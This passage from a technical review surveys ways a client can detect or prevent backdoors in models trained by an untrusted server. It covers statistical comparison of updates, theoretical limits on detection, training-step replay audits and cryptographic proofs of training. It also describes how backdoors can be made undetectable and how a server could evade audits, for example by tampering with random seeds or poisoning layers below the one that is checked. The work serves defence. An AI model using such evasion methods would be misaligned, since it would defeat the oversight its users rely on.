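A provider of fine-tuning services has the opposite problem, because its customers may be the attackers. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives AI agents the customer's training data and the models from before and after fine-tuning. The paper reports that the agents caught about half of the harmful jobs and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, but may miss triggers based on meaning. A client checking a malicious server would be worse off because it wouldn't have the real training data.

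The client can also compare models during use. *CleanGen* (2024) compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of another model as the suspect generates text, and discards tokens to which the suspect assigns a much higher probability. On a triggered prompt, the attacker's text should stand out, so the method doesn't rely on side effects in ordinary answers. But it doesn't assess the model before the client starts using it, and it requires a second model without the same backdoor.

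### Learning the range of honest updates

The most explicit use of benign updates as a baseline comes from work on image classifiers. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents MIST, a method for checking a new version of a trusted model when the fine-tuning data may contain poisoned examples.

1. Split the trusted training data in half. Train a model on one half, then fine-tune it on the other. Repeat this with 15 different splits.
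2. For each class, make a histogram of the values in a late layer of the network over all the test images that the model puts in that class. The researchers call this histogram a spectrum.
3. Measure how far each class's spectrum moves during each of the 15 honest updates.
4. Measure the same movements for the suspect update, and calculate how unusual they are.

The last step uses the squared Mahalanobis distance:

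D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the suspect's movements, one per class, μ is the list of average honest movements, and Σ describes how much the honest movements vary and how they vary together. Suppose there are two classes whose movements are independent. Honest updates move the first spectrum by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the second by 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If an update moves the first by 0.18 and the second by 0.15, it is 4 standard deviations from the average on the first and 1 on the second, so D² is 16 + 1 = 17. With two classes, the threshold that should pass 99.9% of honest updates is 13.8, so MIST would flag this update.

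Pasini and colleagues tested eight attacks on four sets of images and report an average accuracy of 0.95. By their counts, MIST caught 286 of 320 backdoored models and flagged none of what appear to be 40 clean ones. They then put the trusted model through one more honest update before the suspect one, without recalculating the baseline. Accuracy fell to 0.89, almost entirely because of false alarms. MIST now flagged 6 of the 40 clean models, although it still caught 297 of the 320 backdoored ones. (The column headings in their table for this test are in the wrong order, and these counts follow the accuracy figures beside them.)

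So a baseline can go out of date after a single honest update, and the client should recalculate it when the model changes. Pasini and colleagues did not test language models, and a method that makes one histogram per class would need adapting for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more. Training 15 large language models from scratch would also be infeasible, but fine-tuning honest copies of an existing one takes less computation. Bulut trained and checked 1,520 versions of the small Gemma model in 38.5 hours on one workstation. At that rate, 31 honest copies would take less than an hour.

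### When the backdoors in the tests are too typical

Most of these results come from backdoors that researchers planted using ordinary training settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* shows that the choice of settings matters. It tests three detectors for text classifiers, two of which reconstruct the trigger, while the third learns to recognise backdoored models from 100 example models, half of them clean. On a standard set of 140 models from the TrojAI programme, the detectors correctly identified 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and 83% to 100% of the clean ones.

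The researchers then planted their own backdoors with normal, unusually strong and unusually weak training. They made 18 comparisons, covering two datasets, three kinds of trigger and the three detectors. Strong training made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18, and weak training also did so in 12. With strong training, the accuracy of the detector that learns from examples fell from 100% to 0% on one dataset. Its examples had all come from models trained with typical settings, and the strongly trained models looked different from them.

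None of the three detectors compares a suspect model with models honestly trained for the same job, so their failures don't directly apply to the methods in this section. They do suggest that mystery shopping could be vulnerable, because its threshold depends partly on the backdoored models in its pool. A threshold based only on honest updates, like MIST's, doesn't require guessing how an attacker will train, but it can still miss a backdoor that changes the model no more than honest training does.

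## Can a backdoor escape every comparison, and would checking the training steps help?

A client who compares two models' answers can miss a backdoor simply because its trigger is rare. Suppose the models differ on a share p of all inputs, and the client sends both of them q inputs chosen at random. Each query has a chance of 1 − p of missing the difference, so the chance of finding at least one difference is

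1 − (1 − p)^q

To have a 95% chance of seeing the models differ, you need about 3/p queries, where p is the fraction of inputs on which they differ. That is about 300 queries if they differ on one input in a hundred, and about three million if they differ on one in a million.

Three million queries are enough only if the models otherwise agree, but even honest models disagree on some inputs. If two honest models disagree on 1% of inputs, three million queries would produce about 30,000 ordinary disagreements and about three from the backdoor. The total varies by about 170 from one sample to the next, so counting disagreements wouldn't reveal the extra three. The client would need about 90 billion queries before the backdoor's contribution was three times the random variation, and would also have to know the honest disagreement rate to within one part in ten thousand.

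Many triggers are rarer still. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^16 four-word phrases, and the secret phrase used as a trigger may never occur in ordinary text. Because testers are unlikely to hit the trigger by chance, the detection schemes look for side effects, such as a poisoned model refusing harmless instructions, or use the weights to search for something that works like the trigger.

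### Backdoors that no efficient comparison can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a malicious trainer can put a backdoor into any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored models give different answers. "Efficiently" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is a mild assumption because websites and banks rely on them every day.

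The original model can be one that the server trained honestly. Any efficient test that uses only the model's answers would then pass the backdoored version as often as the honest one. More reference inputs or a larger pool of clean models would not help.

This result doesn't cover a client who has the network's weights. Under other cryptographic assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for two simple kinds of model, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who reads every weight and all the training data. They left open whether this extends to other popular training methods.

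The theorem concerns what a skilled attacker can build on purpose. It does not imply that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors. The backdoors in experiments so far came from training a network on examples containing the trigger, and many of them visibly changed its answers to inputs without the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that attacks based on poisoned data would probably fail to meet their stronger standard, because existing statistical defences detect traces of them.

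However, a malicious server doesn't have to use ordinary training. Gu and colleagues already allowed their attacker to set the weights by hand. A client still has good reason to reject a model that is a large distance from honest models, but can't conclude from a small distance that a model is clean, no matter how many inputs the client tries.

### Judging inputs instead of models

A client that can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input triggers one. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem as a game.

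1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and a clean model from an agreed family of models.
2. A referee draws one input at random to be the trigger.
3. The attacker picks another model from the family, which gives a different answer to the trigger but agrees with the clean model on all but a share ε of inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger. The defender has to say which it is.

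The defender can win by predicting what the model ought to answer for an input, based on the model's own answers to a sample of ordinary inputs. It repeats the prediction many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the model's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. For a stop sign with a yellow sticker, the backdoored model answers "speed limit", but predictions based on its answers to ordinary signs would mostly be "stop".

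How well this works depends on the family's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that models in the family can label in every possible combination. In the proof, the defender's error rate is at most about 15 × d × ε. If the backdoor affects one input in a million and d is 1,000, the defender is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time. If d is 100,000, the bound is more than 100% and so guarantees nothing. Large neural networks can have VC dimensions in the millions.

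The general strategy also takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can win when the family includes all programs of moderate size. With decision trees and uniformly random inputs, the defender needs no more time than it takes to run one tree. It is unclear where the networks people train in practice fall between these cases.

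The proof requires the trigger to be chosen at random. If attackers could choose their own triggers, as real attackers do, the defender would have no general way to tell the original model from the altered one. The result is a reason to look for run-time checks, but it doesn't yet provide a method the carmaker could install in a car.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client could also try to make any backdoor harmless without finding out whether there is one, for example by training the returned model a little further on clean data. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can build a backdoor that survives such training.

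They also analyse adding random noise to every input before the model sees it, which can mask a faint trigger. The client has to know roughly how much the trigger could change the input, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it. A sticker completely replaces the pixels it covers, so noise strong enough to hide it might also make the sign unreadable.

A method by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, which Christiano and colleagues describe, instead works out an answer that is accurate on average, using only queries to the suspect model. An old trick for linear functions shows how this is possible. If f is linear, then for any r

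f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

A client who suspects that x contains a trigger can pick r at random, query the model on x + r and on r, and subtract. If both queries look like random inputs and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the chance that it makes the result wrong is at most two in a million, and the client does not have to learn whether x was a trigger. In some cases the researchers can also reconstruct an entire clean model. Their guarantees cover functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial, which are much simpler than a network that recognises traffic signs from pixels.

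### Checking the training instead of the model

None of these responses lets a client certify an ordinary deep network, so the remaining option is to check how the server trained it. A short seed determines the random choices made during training. If the client fixes the seed, the starting weights, the data and the settings, and every computer does the arithmetic identically, there is only one correct result. An auditor can then repeat a training step and compare the weights. A mismatch shows that the server did something else, even if the change affects no answer the client would ever see.

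In the bomb-sticker example, the honest weights were (1, 0, 0) and the backdoored ones were (1, 0, 1). The two models scored every ordinary sign identically. But an auditor who repeated the training would get 0 for the third weight and notice the tampering.

The client also has to control the random numbers. In the stronger result of Goldwasser and colleagues, the malicious trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who reused the trainer's numbers would get the same backdoored model and approve it. The researchers suggest that the client supply the numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them fairly, or that several parties generate them together. They also note that this kind of check suits a provider that only supplies computing power. If the provider also designs the training, the client has no agreed procedure to check against.

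### Getting two computers to agree

Repeating a step exactly is difficult because different computers round differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several causes of mismatches besides the order of additions. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0.0001 if the chip rounds only at the end, but 0 if it first rounds the product, 1.0201, to 1.02. Apple's graphics processors also treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, whereas Nvidia's keep them by default. The same seed also gives different random numbers on different makes of chip.

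An auditor could allow for this by accepting small mismatches. But a server could then hide small changes among them, and these can add up over thousands of steps.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn instead wrote software that fixes the order of every sum and makes all machines resolve every other discrepancy the same way. They used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, and published a fingerprint of the model's state after every step. Anyone can repeat a step on an Nvidia or Apple graphics processor, or an ordinary computer processor, and get the same result to the last bit. Repeating the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so they want many volunteers to check a few steps each.

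This exactness made training about five times as expensive as with ordinary optimised software. But it would spare clients the main difficulty with RTTD, which needs about six honest servers because honest results vary. If honest results are identical, one honest server is enough to show that something is wrong. The client can then find the first step at which two servers' fingerprints differ and have a trusted machine repeat just that step.

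### Proof-of-learning and its successors

The idea of verifying training by repeating parts of it has a history. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed it mainly so that trainers could prove they had done the work, for instance in a dispute over a stolen model. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and keeps a record of the data and settings. A verifier picks some of these stretches, repeats them, and accepts each one if its own weights are within a distance δ of the saved ones. The condition for choosing δ is

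reproduction error < δ ≪ reference distance

The reproduction error is the distance caused by low-level randomness such as rounding, and the reference distance is how far apart two complete, independent runs end up.

The gap allowed between the two leaves room for cheating. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later researchers found ways to make false proofs with little computation, citing *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) among other papers. Fixing these weaknesses seems to require a better theory of how training behaves. The tolerance is a particular problem for detecting backdoors, because a backdoor may need only a small change to the weights.

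*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for checking how language models are fine-tuned. The server commits to a record of every LoRA fine-tuning step and seals the whole record at the end. The auditor draws random steps to check only after the record is sealed, so the server can't adjust it to suit the draw. The auditor then restores the nearest saved state, repeats the steps from there, and requires an exact match, with no tolerance.

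When the hardware and software matched, 2,100 repeated training steps of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters came out identical to the last bit. The settings and record-keeping this requires slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts.

Xia and colleagues planted three faults in a 100-step training run and had the auditor draw ten steps to check. The auditor rejected step 35, where the server had reported no change in the weights, but repeating the step changed them by 0.085. Training took 363 seconds, and the audit took about 145, even though it stopped at the first fault it found.

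The chance of checking at least one bad step follows the same rule as for RTTD. With ten checks in 200 steps, the chance is 5% if there is one bad step and 41% if there are ten. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by favouring steps with unusual losses or weight changes. This cut audit time by half or more when the server had raised the learning rate in some steps. When the server had skipped updates instead, the audit took 38% longer because the skipped steps didn't look unusual.

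None of the faults in these language-model runs was a backdoor. Training on secret examples should also change the weights and so fail an exact check, but the experiments don't show this.

### Checking only the last layer

Seddik and colleagues proposed a less demanding check in October 2025, in the paper where they measured refusals of untriggered instructions. Their auditor follows the training one step at a time.

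1. The server trains for one step and hands over the new weights, along with the data and settings it says it used.
2. The auditor takes the weights from before the step, freezes most of the network, and recomputes the update for the last layer only. This is the layer that turns activations into logits.
3. It measures the straight-line distance between its own version of the last layer and the server's.
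4. If the distance is above a threshold, it rejects the step. The threshold comes from repeated honest runs.

The last layer is a sensible place to look because the training targets affect it directly. For each token, the gradient of its weights is

(p − y) × h

Here p is the list of probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, y is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others, and h is the list of activations entering the layer. If the server has secretly replaced the target "Sure" with "Sorry", y changes for both words, and so do their weights. Gradient computation also starts at the last layer, so the auditor can stop early. The four models tested had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. For one of them, Falcon, checking a step was sometimes three times as fast as training it.

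When 10% of a batch was poisoned, the last layer moved noticeably further from the auditor's version than in an honest step in every model except Llama. In Llama, the shift appeared only when 50% was poisoned, although 10% was enough to make the model refuse most triggered instructions. Checking a few more layers made the poisoning easier to detect. The poisoning was also easier to detect when the server ran extra poisoned steps and hid them from the auditor. Three hidden steps more than tripled the distance.

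Seddik and colleagues report how distances compare with those of honest steps, but not how often the test would catch an attack or wrongly flag an honest server. Their method also requires identical hardware, and it doesn't suit LoRA, which normally doesn't change the last layer. Freezing the earlier layers causes no error over a single step, because the last layer's gradient depends only on the weights before that step. Over several steps, the server's earlier layers change while the frozen ones don't, and the check became less sensitive in a test with Llama.

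A more serious gap is that a server could return a correct update for the last layer and a poisoned one for the layers before it. The next check would start from the altered weights and find nothing wrong. Seddik and colleagues tested poisoned batches and hidden steps, but not this evasion. The auditor can prevent it by recomputing every layer, but then the check takes as long as training.

### Auditing one step in ten

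Checking every step takes a lot of compute, even at a third of the compute used for training. In July 2026, Seddik and colleagues analysed audits of a random 10% of steps, using their simulation of 100 trainers, half of them malicious. Without audits, the backdoor in that simulation had an attack success rate of 99.5%.

In the new version, each audit of a malicious step had a 90% chance of catching it. The owner then made a 20% cut to the offender's selection weight, which determines how often it gets to train. After 10,000 steps, the attack success rate was 7.2%, averaged over ten runs. The audits added less than 3% to the running time and didn't reduce accuracy on clean images.

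The audits alone catch only 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of malicious steps, so most of the benefit must come from the penalties. But these seem too mild to explain the result. Malicious trainers carry out at most about 5,000 of the 10,000 steps. The owner catches about 450 of these, or nine per malicious trainer. Nine cuts of 20% leave each with about 13% of its original weight, so malicious trainers would still carry out about 12% of the steps at the end. This backdoor takes only two malicious steps to insert and then survives about 27 honest ones, so by the paper's formulas it would be working at least 70% of the time. The simulation may have used a harsher penalty than the paper describes. Until someone repeats the simulation, the idea of combining audits with penalties deserves more confidence than the 7.2% figure.

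The result also rests on several assumptions:

- The audits were simulated. The researchers attribute the detection rate of 0.9 to their last-layer check, but the paper on that check gives no such rate.
- Attackers don't know when training will end.
- The backdoor fades quickly under honest training, unlike the one that Souly and colleagues put into a language model.
- The owner has honest trainers to turn to. A client with one malicious server can't shift the work to anyone else.

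A client with a single server would have to rely on the 9%. If the server tampered with 25 steps, the client would have about a 90% chance of catching it. If it tampered with only two, the chance would be 17%.

### Proofs that need no repetition

With a cryptographic proof of training, the client doesn't have to repeat any steps. The server first commits to the data and the model by publishing a fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later. It then produces a proof that the agreed training on that data leads to those weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the client learns nothing else about the data or the model. Any false step makes the proof fail, except with negligible probability, so the client doesn't need to sample steps or tolerate small mismatches. Checking a proof is quick but producing one is slow, and proving that a model was trained as agreed is much harder than proving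 that it computed a single answer correctly, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) presented a system called Kaizen in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. In their preprint, proving one training step of an image network with 10 million parameters took 22 minutes, with only 16 images per batch. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a later figure of 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, in *zkLLMPoT*. At that speed, proving the 90,000-step job in the RTTD example would take two and a half years, although the client could check the proof in a fraction of a second.

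Proving time varies a great deal between systems. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for an eight-layer network, also with 10 million parameters, and 64 examples per batch. At that speed, 90,000 steps would take about a day. The two systems handle different networks, and Kaizen does extra work to merge the proofs of all the steps into a single short one.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) reports proofs of LoRA fine-tuning on language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving one step on a single example took 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 minutes for the commitments. Proving a pass through 1,000 examples, one at a time, would take about three days for the smallest model and nine for the slowest. The client could check each step's proof in under four seconds. These proving times may be practical for a small, sensitive job, but not for routine fine-tuning on a large dataset.

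Liang and colleagues' own system needs only 41 to 59 seconds for the main operations of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It proves how well a finished model scores on inputs that the auditor picks after the trainer has committed to the weights, but despite its name, it doesn't prove anything about training. A backdoored model could pass this test for the same reason it passes an accuracy test on held-out photographs.

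### Which check suits which client?

Repeating training steps usually takes much less computing time than proving that they were done correctly. In one small comparison in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), training took 11 seconds and auditing took 13.5. The table compares both ways of checking the training steps with comparing the models' answers.

| | Comparing answers | Repeating training steps | Cryptographic proof |
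|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Honest models to compare with, from one extra training run to a pool of 28 models | About one extra step for each step repeated, plus slower training | From under a second to many minutes per step, for the server |
| What the checker needs | Answers, and for some methods the weights | Data, settings, saved weights and usually matching hardware | The proof, the agreed recipe and the commitments |
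| What a pass establishes | The test found no suspicious difference on the inputs it used | The server followed the recipe in the steps checked | The server followed the recipe in every step proved |

RTTD falls between the first two columns. Because it compares behaviour, it works even when the servers have different hardware.

A carmaker that wrote its own training recipe and can insist on full records should prefer repeating the training exactly. A mismatch is much clearer evidence than an unusual distance, and the check doesn't depend on how well the attacker has hidden the backdoor. A customer of a proprietary service that keeps its weights and methods secret can't repeat the training, so it would have to compare answers unless the provider agreed to produce proofs.

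Neither kind of process check protects a client whose own data contain poisoned examples. An auditor who repeated the training exactly would reproduce the backdoor, and a cryptographic proof would certify the backdoored model. Xia and colleagues exclude this case. Comparing answers has the same weakness. The client would have to inspect the data, or compare the model with one trained on examples from another source.
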